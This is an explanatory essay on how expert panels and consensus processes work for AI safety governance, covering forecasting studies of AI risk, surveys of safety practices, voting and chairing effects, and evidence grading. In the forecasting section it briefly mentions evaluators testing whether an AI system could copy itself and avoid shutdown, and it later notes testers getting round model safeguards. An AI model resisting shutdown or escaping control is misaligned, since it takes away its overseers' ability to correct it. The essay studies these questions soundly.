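In April and May 2023, Josh Rosenberg and colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute ran an adversarial collaboration, a joint study in which people who disagreed strongly tried to find out why. They published a journal article about it in 2025. The institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* summarises the method and findings.

Eleven participants were sceptics (nine superforecasters and two experts), and the other 11 were experts worried about AI. Over eight weeks, they read background material, talked online and by video, and looked for events before 2030 that would change their minds. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31.

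The sceptics' median forecast of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10 per cent at the start to 0.12 per cent at the end. The worried participants' median forecast fell from 25 to 20 per cent. Many participants who changed their forecasts said the arguments were not the reason.

Misunderstanding explains little of the disagreement, since each side could summarise the other's case well. Both sides also gave about a 90 per cent chance that by 2100 AI would outperform humans in more than 95 per cent of economically relevant areas. But the median worried participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the median sceptic expected this in 2450. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, whereas the worried group started from the extinction of large animals when humans reached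 their continents.

The best test the participants could find was whether independent evaluators would discover, by 2030, that an AI system could copy itself and avoid shutdown. The organisers calculated that the answer to one of the strongest questions of this kind would, on average, close only about 5 per cent of the gap between the sceptics and the worried group. The groups were much closer when they considered a wider range of bad outcomes over the next thousand years, which the sceptics gave a probability of 30 per cent and the worried group 40 per cent.

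The organisers had chosen people who disagreed with each other, so an ordinary panel would probably converge more. Scientists who take part in adversarial collaborations rarely abandon their theories. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, a survey of such scientists, about 34 per cent reported that someone's beliefs had shifted, 24 per cent reported that nobody's had, and most of the rest said that it was complicated.

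With views this far apart, a panel's median can depend almost entirely on who is chosen. Suppose each member of a panel of nine holds the final median view of their own side. With five sceptics and four worried experts, the panel's median is 0.12 per cent. With four sceptics and five worried experts, it is 20 per cent. Swapping one seat moved the GPs' panel from 6 to 7, but here it multiplies the estimated risk by more than 160. The averages would be closer together, at about 9 and 11 per cent, but nobody on the panel believes either figure.

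### What counts as a catastrophe

The 272 experts in the Delphi study put the chance of a catastrophe from dangerous AI capabilities by 2030 at 21.5 per cent, about 60 times the tournament experts' 0.35 per cent for AI as a whole and more than 2,000 times the superforecasters' figure. Saeri and colleagues note that their definition of a catastrophe was more lenient. It required one million deaths, while the tournament's required about 800 million.

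No one has asked the same people to use both definitions, so the effect of the difference is uncertain, but a rough calculation shows it could be large. Suppose that a disaster becomes ten times less likely each time the death toll rises a hundredfold. A disaster that kills 800 million people would then be about 28 times less likely than one that kills a million. The Delphi panel's 21.5 per cent would fall to about 0.8 per cent, which is roughly twice the tournament experts' estimate and still about 76 times the superforecasters'.

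The Delphi panel's definition also covered financial and political disasters in which nobody died. Saeri and colleagues reported averages, while the tournament reported medians, which probably raised their figures further. Their experts also answered three years later, after AI had improved faster than most of the tournament's forecasters expected. But the tournament's forecasts covered eight years and the Delphi study's covered five, which should have made the tournament's figures higher.

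The different definitions could therefore explain most of the gap between the two sets of experts. They are unlikely to explain the gap between experts and superforecasters, because both groups answered the same question in the tournament and their estimates still differed 35-fold.

The choice of group also affects how others quote the results. Saeri and colleagues write in their introduction that the tournament forecasters put the chance of human extinction from AI this century at roughly 3 per cent, but that was the AI experts' median. The superforecasters, who made up most of the participants, put it at 0.38 per cent.

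### Whether company staff answer differently

Guidelines depend on judgements about safety practices as well as forecasts. When AI company staff make these judgements, the two patterns that Hutchings and Raine found have opposite effects. Staff may favour many of these practices because they carry them out, as surgeons favour surgery. But they would also have to meet any resulting rules, and people tend to be harsh on criteria that apply to themselves.

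In April and May 2023, Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues asked experts whether companies trying to build artificial general intelligence (AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of mental tasks) should adopt each of 50 practices (*Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, 2023). They invited 92 people and 51 replied. On a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree), the average answer was 1.39. For 49 of the 50 practices, a majority agreed at least somewhat.

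Schuett and colleagues suspect that the abstract wording encouraged agreement. Disagreement was highest, at 16.2 per cent, over whether companies should avoid releasing models far more capable than any existing model.

Company staff agreed more than the other two groups. The table shows each group's average answers, both overall and for the practices where the paper gives separate figures for all three groups.

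| Practice | Company staff | Universities | Civil society |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 50 practices | 1.54 | 1.16 | 1.36 |
| Let AI companies scrutinise one another | 1.2 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Give independent researchers access to released models | 1.4 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Notify other AI companies before release | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.0 |
| Notify the people affected before release | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.3 |
| Notify a suitable state body before release | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.0 |

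The overall difference was statistically significant, but it is weaker evidence than it appears. Schuett and colleagues compared 25 company staff with 13 academics, so their test statistic could not exceed 325 if each person counted once. They report a value of 325,295, so the test must have treated each rating as if it came from a different person. This makes results look more certain than they are, and Carpenter and colleagues criticise many earlier medical studies for the same mistake.

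None of the differences on individual practices was significant, and with 50 practices some large gaps would appear by chance, but the differences form a plausible pattern. Company staff were more supportive than other respondents of scrutiny by other companies. They were less supportive of notifying a state body and of pausing development after finding dangerous capabilities (1.4 against 1.9 for pausing). Schuett and colleagues took some of the 50 practices from what companies already did or planned to do, which may partly explain why staff liked the list as a whole.

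*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a larger and more recent project, in which 339 experts make monthly forecasts about AI. According to a summary of the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement, economists, computer scientists, industry staff and policy experts differed only slightly in their forecasts. Superforecasters mostly agreed with the experts but expected somewhat slower progress. This suggests that the large gaps in the tournament may be peculiar to questions about extinction and other remote disasters. But the panel forecasts what AI will do and how people will use it. Company staff and academics could agree about that and still disagree about what the law should require of companies.

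The effect of panel members' region is harder to assess. In Saeri's study, 79 per cent of the experts came from Europe or North America. The medical evidence gives no reason to expect a consistent difference between countries, but it may not apply to AI. Doctors in different countries treat much the same diseases, whereas an AI expert whose country has no large AI developer may be more concerned about dependence on foreign companies than about how those companies test their models.

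### Who accepts the invitation

A panel's membership depends on whom the organisers invite and on who accepts. Carpenter and colleagues invited people at random from national lists, but only about 6 per cent of the GPs they invited to meetings took part, compared with about 16 per cent of the mental health professionals. The GPs who came were typical of English GPs in age and sex, but they may still have been unusually interested in mental health, which a comparison of age and sex would not reveal.

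Experts who think AI risk is large are probably the most likely to accept an invitation to a panel about it. Suppose 30 per cent of the experts in a field are very worried. If 40 per cent of them accept and only 15 per cent of their colleagues do, the worried experts will make up 53 per cent of the panel, and the panel's median may come from their side. The overall response rate in this example is 22.5 per cent, close to the 20 per cent that Saeri and colleagues achieved among the people they could track.

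A panel could also underrepresent the people most worried about AI. Some of them may refuse to join a panel they see as a substitute for regulation, and company employees may need their employer's permission to speak. These are guesses, and an organiser can't check them without recording who declined.

A high response rate limits how much the missing answers could change the result. In Schuett's survey, 98 per cent of respondents supported tests for dangerous capabilities. If all 41 people who did not reply had opposed them, about 54 per cent of those invited would still have been in favour. With a response rate of 20 per cent, even unanimous support among respondents would guarantee the support of only one in five of those invited.

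But the response rate doesn't measure how representative the invitation list was. Schuett and colleagues acknowledge that their list probably favoured people they already knew, and that it leaned towards specialists in the safety and governance of advanced AI. They suggest adding people from aviation, nuclear power and other industries where accidents can be disastrous. In the adversarial collaboration, the worried experts came through referrals from the effective altruism movement, many of whose members regard AI as a leading threat to humanity, and from staff at the project's funder, Open Philanthropy. Recruiting this way made sense for a debate that needed worried experts, but it would give a poor estimate of how many experts are worried.

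### Drawing names from a list

Researchers can draw doctors' names from medical registers, but AI safety has no register, so an organiser would first have to build one from nominations. Companies, universities, government testing bodies, civil society groups and known critics of AI risk research could each nominate more people than there are seats, and the organiser could then draw names at random. This would prevent the organiser from picking favourites, and would prevent the nominating bodies from doing so if their lists were long enough.

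A purely random draw is risky for a small panel. If a field is evenly split between two camps and an organiser draws nine names, there is about an 18 per cent chance that one camp will get at least seven seats. Drawing separately from each camp or profession avoids this. Shekelle and colleagues used this method for their heart and hysterectomy panels.

When someone declines, the organiser should draw a replacement from the same group and publish the number of refusals from each group. The organiser could also ask everyone on the list one or two of the panel's main questions before choosing anyone. If the people who decline give much lower estimates of risk than those who accept, readers will know that the panel leans towards higher estimates.

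Some experts can contribute without a vote, as the speakers at NIH conferences did. According to Fretheim and colleagues, the UK's National Institute for Health and Clinical Excellence involved specialists more closely. The specialists sat with the members of its guideline groups and joined fully in the discussion, but they could not vote and had no part in the final wording.

A random draw doesn't settle how many seats each group should have. That is partly a political choice, but the organiser can quickly show how much it affects the result by leaving out one group at a time. Suppose a panel of 12 has to decide how large a rise in novices' success rate on a dangerous laboratory task should stop a model's release. The four company members propose 20, 25, 25 and 30 percentage points, the four academics 10, 15, 20 and 20, and the four members from civil society 5, 10, 10 and 15. The median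 is 17.5 points. Without the company members it falls to 12.5, and without the civil society members it rises to 20. A model that raises the success rate by 15 points would therefore be below the full panel's threshold but above the one set without the company members.

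## Chairs, facilitators and drafting committees

A chair leads the panel and often has opinions on the subject. A facilitator, or moderator, manages the discussion and should stay neutral. In a drafting committee, a few people write the text and everyone else comments. According to *Developing clinical practice guidelines*, making a guideline involves a technical process of reviewing the evidence and a social process of deciding together what the evidence means. Researchers have paid much less attention to the social process.

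### How a chair can change the result

A chair who sets the order of votes can sometimes decide the outcome. Suppose a panel has three camps of equal size and must choose whether to hold back models that raise novices' success rate by 10 percentage points, hold them back only at 20 points, or set no threshold and review each model separately.

| Camp | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
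|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 points | 20 points | Separate review |
| B | 20 points | Separate review | 10 points |
| C | Separate review | 10 points | 20 points |

Two of the three camps prefer 10 points to 20, two prefer 20 points to separate review, and two prefer separate review to 10 points. If the chair first puts 10 points against 20, 10 wins but then loses to separate review. If the chair starts with 20 points against separate review, 20 wins but then loses to 10. Whichever option the chair holds back for the second vote wins. Murphy and colleagues list such cycles among the known paradoxes of voting. A panel avoids this problem if its members rate every option privately.

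The order of agenda items also matters because time runs out. In research that Murphy and colleagues review, groups under heavy time pressure focused on finishing, and members' initial preferences had more influence. Discussion may therefore have little effect on decisions about items left to the end of a long day.

The chair also decides whom to call on, which matters because groups mostly talk about what everyone already knows. In experiments by the psychologist Garold Stasser, groups chose a president for a student organisation. Some facts about the candidates went to every member and others to only some, and members mentioned the shared facts more often. If only one member of an AI panel has seen a model fail a test, the failure may never come up unless the chair asks what each person knows that the others might not.

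In an ordinary committee, the chair sums up the discussion and proposes a group judgement. If the chair says "we seem to be settling on 20 points", anyone who disagrees has to object aloud.

Whoever writes the first draft decides which issues get a paragraph and which wording others must argue to change. Even so, when three groups of doctors started from the same draft guide to sinusitis, one ended up with quite different rules from the other two. To measure the effect of a draft, researchers would need to give similar groups different drafts.

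The chair can influence the result by deciding when the discussion ends. Suppose each show of hands is equally likely to go either way. A chair who calls up to four votes, and stops at the first one with the preferred result, will get that result 94 per cent of the time (1 − 0.5⁴). The real advantage would be smaller because members' views carry over from one vote to the next. Fixing the number of votes in advance would remove this advantage.

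### Who speaks and who prevails

Pagliari and Grimshaw (2002), in *Impact of group structure and process on multidisciplinary evidence-based guideline development*, recorded a panel developing a guideline for general practice. The panel held four three-hour meetings over a year. The researchers calculated each member's share of the words spoken at the meetings that member attended.

The chair spoke most, and the hospital consultants and invited experts also spoke a great deal. The panel's three GPs spoke much less, although the guideline was for GPs. The nurse and the pharmacist spoke least.

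Rank is only one possible explanation. The panel's only nurse had no colleague to back her up, and the three quietest members were three of the panel's five women. Pagliari and Grimshaw did not analyse the guideline itself, so they can't show that the consultants changed a recommendation by talking more. But their study does show that a friendly meeting can be unequal. They sorted every remark into one of 12 types, and found plenty of jokes and agreement and very little tension.

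Only four of the 19 core members attended all four meetings, and the chair was one of them. When important members were missing, the group often had to revisit a topic later. When attendance varies this much, a panel probably relies heavily on the chair's account of what it decided last time.

Murphy and colleagues describe a larger study of six consensus conferences that found a similar pattern. About a third of the panel members took part continuously, a third now and then, and a third very little. Participants rated the most expert members' contribution at 4.75 out of 5 and the least expert members' at 2.89.

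Knowledge can count for more than talkativeness or rank when a question has a correct answer. In one experiment, groups ranked 15 items by their usefulness for surviving a crash landing on the moon, a task with a correct answer. The members who talked most seemed most influential to the others, but those who knew most had more actual influence. Another experiment compared groups of equal and unequal status. On a problem with a demonstrably correct answer, whoever found the answer tended to persuade the group, regardless of rank. On one of two questions of judgement, the group tended to adopt the higher-ranking members' view. A panel that sets a safety threshold faces both kinds of question, and rank is a greater danger on questions of judgement, because nobody can prove a senior colleague wrong.

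Private ratings reduce this influence but may not remove it. In medical panels that rated operations before and after a discussion, primary-care doctors moved further towards the group's initial median than specialists did. For widening a blocked heart artery, the primary-care doctors' average score for this movement was 0.76, compared with 0.33 for the doctors who perform the procedure. The scores don't show whether the primary-care doctors deferred to the specialists or learned from them.

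### What raises disagreement

In *An experimental study of determinants of the extent of disagreement*, Hutchings, Raine and colleagues (2005) tested whether changing the procedure changes how far a panel agrees. They studied 135 GPs and 42 mental health professionals in 16 groups, which rated the same four treatments for the same three conditions as the groups in Carpenter's experiment. The groups differed in whether they received a systematic review of the research, whether they combined GPs with mental health professionals or contained only GPs, and whether they assumed realistic or ideal health-care resources.

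None of these three features significantly affected disagreement within the groups, but the subject under discussion did. Members agreed more closely about cognitive behavioural therapy and behavioural therapy than about antidepressants and brief psychodynamic therapy. They also agreed more closely about patients who were depressed or who were willing to try any treatment.

Hutchings and colleagues conclude that the technique is robust because the extent of disagreement did not depend on how they ran it. Their experiment does not support so broad a conclusion, because they varied three features but not the facilitator, and with only 16 groups they could have missed a modest effect.

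Their measure is the average distance between members' ratings and the group's median, so it also misses cases where a procedure changes the group's advice but not how much members disagree. For example, if a panel gives ratings of 3, 5, 7, 7, 8, 8, 8, 9 and 9, the median is 8 and the average distance from it is 1.33. If a persuasive chair talked every member down by two points, the median would fall to 6 and the verdict would change from "appropriate" to "uncertain", but the average distance would still be 1.33.

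### Whether a good facilitator helps

Handbooks and researchers, including Pagliari and Grimshaw in *The potential influence of small group processes on guideline development*, recommend a skilled chair. Schünemann and Akl (2022), in *Checklist for Guideline Panel or Guideline Development Group Chairs*, tell chairs to prepare for the meeting by studying the evidence tables, the members' declared interests and the controversial issues.

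The advice to use a good facilitator is sensible, but few experiments support it. Murphy and colleagues grade this recommendation C, meaning that it rests on common sense, and say there is "no rigorous evidence" behind it. They cite one experiment in which groups with a facilitator made better decisions, and another in which the facilitator may have helped the group's cohesion but not its decisions. Nominal groups, whose members write down their ideas before discussing them, tended to do better in studies that used facilitators. But those studies also followed the original method most closely, so the facilitators may not have caused the better results.

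The evidence is better for having the chair speak last. In several experiments, groups produced more options when the leader held back an opinion instead of opening with it. More options don't guarantee a better choice, but the practice is easy to adopt.

### The moderator in the RAND/UCLA method

In their manual, Fitch and colleagues call the moderator the most important person in the panel process. They prefer a doctor who knows the research but does not specialise in the treatment under review, because a specialist would be biased. Sometimes a second moderator with more experience of the method shares the job.

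Before the meeting, the moderator contacts each member to ask whether the list of scenarios covers the full range of patients. After the first ratings come in, the moderator spends one or two days choosing what to discuss. The members see their own ratings and an anonymous tally of everyone's. The moderator also sees who gave each rating, so may notice that heart specialists favour widening the artery in a certain kind of patient while surgeons oppose it.

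The moderator also looks for illogical patterns. For example, a panel might rate a heart procedure as uncertain for patients with strong hearts, appropriate for those with weaker hearts, and uncertain again for those with the weakest. The panelists may have a good medical reason for this, or they may have been tired.

At the meeting, the moderator tells members to ignore cost, to think of an average patient in an average hospital, and not to feel obliged to agree. According to the manual, the moderator can ask a member whose rating differs from everybody else's how they would approach such a patient, but should not ask why they rated differently. Eye contact or a chat over coffee can draw out a quiet member, and looking away from a talkative one works better than a confrontation. If members keep arguing about something that no study can settle, the moderator moves on.

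Some disagreements disappear when the moderator finds that members had different patients in mind. The panel can then split the scenario into two and rate each one. An AI panel might split "a model that helps novices" into "a model that anyone can download" and "a model that the company can switch off". The manual warns moderators not to suggest such splits too quickly, because members sometimes find after more discussion that the distinction would not change their ratings.

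This moderator can influence the result considerably, mainly by choosing which scenarios the group discusses. But every member then rates the scenarios again in private, so the moderator can't mistake silence for support or announce an agreement that the ratings don't show. Members also fill in a questionnaire about how well the moderator led the group and how much the discussion influenced them. An organiser running several panels could use the answers to check whether some moderators sway members more than others.

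### The International AI Safety Report

The International AI Safety Report has no such rating. It came out of the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, where world leaders called for a shared account of the evidence. The British government, as host, commissioned the first report and chose the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio to chair it.

For the 2026 edition, Bengio led a writing team of more than 30 people, including two lead writers and three chapter leads. The secretariat came from the UK AI Security Institute, which is part of the British government, and from Mila, the Quebec research institute Bengio founded.

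Bengio and colleagues report that outside specialists reviewed early drafts. A combined draft then went to senior advisers, representatives of companies and civil society, and an Expert Advisory Panel nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations. The published list of nominating countries includes China but not the United States, where most of the leading AI companies are based. The writers considered all the comments and used them "where appropriate".

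The advisory panel gave only technical feedback and did not endorse any policy. The writing team had full discretion over the content. This protects the science from governments that might want to soften an awkward finding, but a panel member who thinks a passage is wrong can only try to persuade the writers.

The description of the process mentions no vote, threshold for agreement or minority statement. Disagreement among scientists can appear in the text as uncertainty instead. For example, Bengio and colleagues write that AI progress by 2030 could plausibly slow down, continue at its current rate or speed up dramatically. Readers can't tell from this how many of the experts expect each outcome.

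The report makes no policy recommendations because it is meant to give policymakers evidence and leave the choices to them. This probably also helps diplomatically, because experts from countries as different as China and Britain can comment on the evidence without committing their governments to a rule.

The choice of topics can still influence policy. After a consultation, the 2026 edition narrowed its scope to risks from the most advanced systems and dropped several subjects that the 2025 edition had covered, including bias, privacy, copyright and environmental harm. Saeri's experts put environmental harm among the five risks most likely to cause a catastrophe even with pragmatic efforts. The narrower scope may well be right, because few of those experts rated environmental harm and Bengio and colleagues intend their report to complement broader assessments. But a minister who reads only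 this report will not learn about environmental harm.

Between editions of the International AI Safety Report, smaller teams write updates. *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) had about a dozen writers and covered technical safeguards and risk management. It had the same chair, limits on the advisory panel and disclaimer as the full report. It appeared in November 2025, three months before the next full edition, and already included the finding that at least 12 companies had frameworks for managing the risks of their most advanced models.

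### The Singapore Consensus

The *Singapore Consensus* sets priorities for AI safety research. According to the first edition (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a committee of eight produced a consultation draft and sent it to everyone attending a conference in Singapore. Participants commented in writing and in person, and the organisers revised the text several times so that it would express "points of broad consensus". The organisers of the 2026 edition followed a similar process. Neither edition's account of the process mentions a vote or defines broad consensus.

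| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Committee | 8 members | 14 members |
| Starting text | Committee's consultation draft | Update of the 2025 edition |
| Conference | 26 April | 18–19 May |
| Participants | More than 100, from 11 countries | More than 100, from 13 countries |
| Main headings | Risk assessment, development, control | The same three, plus societal resilience |
| Additional report | None | Ten principles for managing AI agents |

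All eight members of the first committee came from universities or Mila. They stayed on in 2026, when six more joined, including an official from the Singapore agency that helped run the conference and a representative of the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI companies. The committee's job may also have changed. Its members designed the draft in 2025, but in 2026 they received it for comment along with the conference participants. The larger, more varied committee may therefore have had less control over the text than the first one.

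The new edition also sorts its research priorities into seven policy areas, such as cyberattacks, child safety and the safety of models that anyone can download. It lists urgent research for each area but does not rank the areas, so it offers little help to a funder who can afford only two and must choose. Ranking the areas would probably have forced the participants to disagree openly.

The Singapore Consensus and the International AI Safety Report support many of the same conclusions, but they are not the work of two independent panels. The Singapore organisers drew on the report for their research proposals. Bengio chairs the report and sits on the Singapore committee, and three other members of that committee are senior advisers to the report. Stephen Casper, a lead writer of the Singapore Consensus, is also in the report's writing group.

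### Speed, coherence and silence

Leaving the text to a chair or a small team is fast. The second Singapore conference took place in May 2026 and its document came out in July, whereas NIH needed 12 to 15 months just to prepare a conference. A small team can also keep a long text consistent. If a hundred people voted on every sentence of the International AI Safety Report, the result would probably be contradictory or very bland.

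A named chair can also answer for the result. Bengio has "ultimate responsibility" for the report, so critics know whom to question, while members of a large panel can each blame the majority. The disclaimer weakens this advantage. Under it, the report does not necessarily represent the views of the chair, any individual writer or adviser, or the governments behind it, so Bengio may have to answer for claims he does not agree with.

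The main drawback is that nobody can measure the agreement. Suppose 100 people attend a conference and 24 comment on a draft section, 12 in favour and 12 against. Support is 88 per cent if the organisers count silence as assent, 50 per cent among those who commented, and 12 per cent if everyone who stayed silent disagreed. People may stay silent because they agree, have not read the section, work in a different field, or would rather not contradict a famous committee member.

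This matters most for strong claims. The 2026 Singapore text includes the warning that "A major, AI-enabled biological attack may be possible within months or years". It also welcomes "a high level of expert agreement" on research priorities. A government deciding how urgently to act would want to know whether 95 or 55 of the participants accept the warning, and whether biologists accept it as readily as computer scientists do.

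The organisers of the Singapore report could find out how far participants support each claim without giving up control of the text. Pagliari and Grimshaw suggest asking members to assess each recommendation independently before publication. Participants could privately rate the main report's 13 numbered subsections and its few boldest claims in a few minutes, and the organisers could publish the spread of ratings beside each one. Some governments and companies might discourage their staff from taking part, even anonymously, and opponents could quote low scores. But if half the experts reject a claim, readers ought to know. The same check would suit the EU Code of Practice, where independent chairs also drafted the text.

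### AI as facilitator

Language models can already do some of a facilitator's work, such as summarising research and sorting comments. In *The Human–AI Hybrid Delphi Model*, Speed and Metwally (2025), working at Google, tested a procedure that combines a small panel of experts, a human facilitator and the company's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The model summarises the evidence and answers the questions as an extra respondent, while the facilitator controls the process.

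In the first test, the researchers gave the model questions that six earlier expert groups or guidelines had answered, on subjects such as insomnia, concussion and high blood pressure. They told it to use only public evidence from before each original study. It reached the published conclusion 95 per cent of the time. But the model may have seen those conclusions during its training, and telling it not to use them can't undo that training. Raw agreement can also overstate the model's ability. If the experts had approved 90 per cent of the statements, a program that approved everything would score 90 per cent.

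The second test used a new panel of six clinicians, which reduces the first problem. The panel and the model answered the same 20 questions about chronic insomnia, and the model's answers matched the direction of the panel's on 19 (95 per cent). With so few questions, the true rate could plausibly be as low as 75 per cent. The model's answers also included fewer reasons based on experience and practical constraints, which are a large part of what a panel adds to a literature review.

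For the third test, six senior experts answered 143 questions about endurance running, and six answered 159 about strength and mixed training. The panels reached some form of consensus on more than 90 per cent of the questions. Speed and Metwally report that new themes stopped appearing before the sixth expert's answers, and take this as a sign that small panels can be enough. This suggests that a seventh similar expert would add little, but it is weaker evidence that a different kind of expert would add little.

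The figure of 90 per cent depends partly on what counts as consensus. Strong consensus requires similar reasons and at least 75 per cent agreement, which means five of six experts. Four of six can count as "operational" consensus if the others have only minor reservations. Experts whose ratings vary widely can still reach "conditional" consensus if their reasons are compatible. For example, three coaches might recommend a training plan and three reject it, while all six say it suits only runners without injuries. Calling this conditional agreement is reasonable and more informative than reporting a split, but someone has to judge that the reasons are compatible. In this study, the facilitator made that judgement.

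The facilitator chose and checked the model's sources, wrote its prompts, classified the reasons and settled doubtful cases. Speed and Metwally criticise ordinary Delphi studies because the facilitator's framing can bias what the panel hears, yet their own method gives the facilitator even more to decide. Having a second person classify the same answers without seeing the first person's decisions would show how much the classification depends on who does it.

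The third test also had only one round, so it can't show whether machine-written feedback changes experts' minds. Saeri's AI risk study used a language model to help summarise comments between rounds, but everyone received the same summaries. A proper trial would randomly assign panels to receive either a human or a machine summary of their first-round comments. Each member would then say whether the summary represented their argument fairly, and the organisers would compare how far the ratings moved. They should look especially at members who were alone in their view, since a summary can easily drop an argument that only one person made.

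## Whether panels follow the evidence and turn out to be right

A panel with balanced members and a careful chair can still recommend something that the research does not support. In 2004, Hutchings, Raine and colleagues reported that the verdicts of the 16 groups of GPs and mental health professionals in their experiment agreed with the published research in 51 per cent of 192 scenarios. That is about as good as guessing if there were two possible verdicts, but better than guessing if there were three, since guessing would then match the research about a third of the time.

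### When panels follow the research

The groups agreed with the research more often if they had received a review of it, if its findings fitted what clinicians already believed, and if every member was a GP. Whether the groups assumed realistic or ideal health-care resources made no difference.

The benefit of the review is encouraging, but the review did not bring panel members closer to agreement, so an organiser who measured only agreement would have missed the benefit.

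The effect of clinicians' beliefs is more worrying, because a panel adds little if its members accept research mainly when it confirms what they already think. In recordings of four of the discussions, members weighed the findings against their own clinical experience and their opinions of research in general.

The GPs did better alone even though they knew less about these treatments than the mental health professionals did. This also complicates panel design, because reviewers usually recommend mixed panels. Similarly, according to *Methods underpinning national clinical guidelines for hypertension* (Campbell, Dickinson and colleagues, 2006), an earlier appraisal of guidelines on cholesterol testing found that the more clinical experts took part, the less the recommendations reflected the research.

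The mixed groups were not necessarily wrong. The experiment measured agreement with the literature, not patient outcomes, and the specialists may have known that the trial patients differed from their own. The researchers accepted that panels will sometimes contradict published findings, but wanted them to give their reasons. An AI panel could also give its reasons. If an engineer explains that they rejected a reassuring test because the testers used a poor prompt, someone can rerun the test with a better one.

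### The same research, different grades

Panels can also disagree about how much the same studies prove. Campbell and colleagues, who had helped to write one of the guidelines they examined, compared ten guidelines on high blood pressure, all of which advised patients to eat less salt. Four relied on similar, extensive research, but two graded the advice A, for strong evidence, and the other two graded it B, for evidence open to bias. The two that gave a B had judged the quality of the trials as well as their design. A fifth guideline cited far less research and still gave the advice its top grade.

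The guidelines differed more over which drug to try first, although there were many good trials. Three recommended thiazides, an older class of drug, and graded the advice A. A British guideline recommended either thiazides or a newer class, and graded this broader advice C because it depended on reasoning about how the drugs work. Campbell and colleagues suggest that the British panel either had a strong competing interest or saw more clinical merit in a broader choice. A panel that insists on strong evidence will tend to favour options old enough to have been well tested, which could be a serious drawback in AI.

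### How GRADE works

Methodologists developed the GRADE system to replace incompatible grading schemes like these. More than 110 guideline organisations now endorse it. *How to recognize a trustworthy clinical practice guideline* (Lima, Mirza and Guyatt, 2023) explains that GRADE separates how certain the evidence is from how strongly the panel recommends acting on it.

The panel rates the certainty of the evidence for each outcome as high, moderate, low or very low. Evidence from randomised trials starts at high, and evidence from observational studies starts at low. The panel lowers the rating if the studies have a high risk of bias, give imprecise estimates, contradict one another, or concern different patients or outcomes from the ones that matter. It also lowers the rating if researchers have probably left unfavourable results unpublished.

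In the World Health Organization's guideline on COVID-19, for example, four trials with 10,815 patients supported the drug baricitinib for severe illness. About 130 in every 1,000 patients died with standard care and 110 with the drug. The plausible range was eight to 30 fewer deaths per 1,000. The panel rated the certainty of this evidence as high, but it rated the evidence on whether the drug kept patients off ventilators as moderate because that estimate was less precise.

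A strong recommendation means that all or almost all well-informed people would choose the treatment. A weak one means that most would, but a minority with different values or circumstances would not. A panel should not usually make a strong recommendation on low-certainty evidence, because it can't be confident that the benefits outweigh the harms without knowing how large each is.

Lima and colleagues list four exceptions in which a panel may recommend strongly on weak evidence: when a patient's life is at risk, when a treatment has an uncertain benefit but a certain harm, when two options seem equally good but one is safer or cheaper, or when a catastrophe is possible. Elsewhere they treat a strong recommendation with weak support as a warning sign. They also criticise a guideline on ultrasound for critically ill children, whose panel claimed moderate evidence for 28 of its 39 recommendations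 but cited only seven randomised trials, all about the same use.

### How many medical recommendations have strong support

Much medical advice would fall short of GRADE's highest level. Shigeta, Murayama and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of Financial Conflicts of Interest and Quality of Evidence*, examined 471 recommendations in the American Diabetes Association's 2021 guideline. On the association's own scale, 29 per cent of the recommendations had high-quality evidence, 37 per cent moderate and 13 per cent low. The other 21 per cent relied on expert opinion.

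Other specialties do worse. Shigeta and colleagues cite a finding that high-quality evidence supports about 8 per cent of the recommendations in American heart guidelines, although cardiology has run many large trials. They also report that 65 per cent of the strong recommendations in a hepatitis C guideline relied on a single randomised trial or on expert opinion.

The diabetes panel was not noticeably more cautious when the evidence was weak. It encouraged doctors to do something in 97 per cent of the recommendations that relied on expert opinion and 91 per cent of those with the best evidence. Shigeta and colleagues found no statistically significant link between the quality of evidence and the tone of the advice, so the six-point gap may be due to chance.

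It would therefore be unreasonable to reject an AI guideline only because most of its recommendations haven't been tested in trials. But AI safety guidelines usually don't show readers which recommendations are expert opinion, whereas the diabetes guideline labels the fifth of its advice that is.

### Grading a recommendation on external testing

Suppose a panel considers recommending that developers let independent testers examine their most advanced models before release. Under GRADE, it would first say what it is comparing this with, such as testing by the company's own staff alone. It would then list the outcomes that matter to the public, including the drawbacks, and grade the evidence on each. The result might look like this:

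| Outcome | Evidence available | Likely certainty |
|---|---|---|
| Less serious harm after release | No trials, and serious incidents are rare | Very low |
| More dangerous flaws found before release | Reports on individual models | Low |
| Delay and cost | Companies' records, mostly unpublished | Low |
| Leaks of company secrets | Few public reports | Very low |

For serious harm, the panel could only compare companies or models, so the evidence would start with a rating of low. Companies that invite external testers may be more careful in other ways, which could make external testing look more useful than it is. There are also so few serious incidents that any estimate would be very imprecise. Either problem would be enough to lower the rating to very low.

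The evidence on flaws is better, because outside testers have found ways around models' safeguards and companies have fixed some of these flaws. But a count of flaws is what doctors call a surrogate outcome, a measurement that stands in for the thing people care about. Lima and colleagues give the example of a drug that raises the oxygen in a patient's blood but may not keep the patient alive. Fixing 20 flaws may likewise prevent no harm if an attacker can still use a twenty-first.

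Expert agreement would not raise these grades. Nearly everyone who answered Schuett's survey supported testing for dangerous capabilities, but they were giving opinions, not reporting measured effects. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) find that the field notably lacks stable scientific consensus, which they attribute to rapid technical change. They also distinguish problems on which experts lack consensus from those where experts agree but companies implement the answer badly. More research would help with the first kind, but the second needs a different remedy.

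By default, then, the panel should make a weak recommendation. It could make a strong one under the exception for catastrophes by arguing that a few weeks' delay does little harm compared with releasing a model that helps someone start an epidemic. This is a good argument for testing the most capable models, but a panel could use it to justify almost any precaution. To prevent that, the panel should describe the catastrophe, explain how testing would help avert it, and label the advice "strong recommendation, very low certainty".

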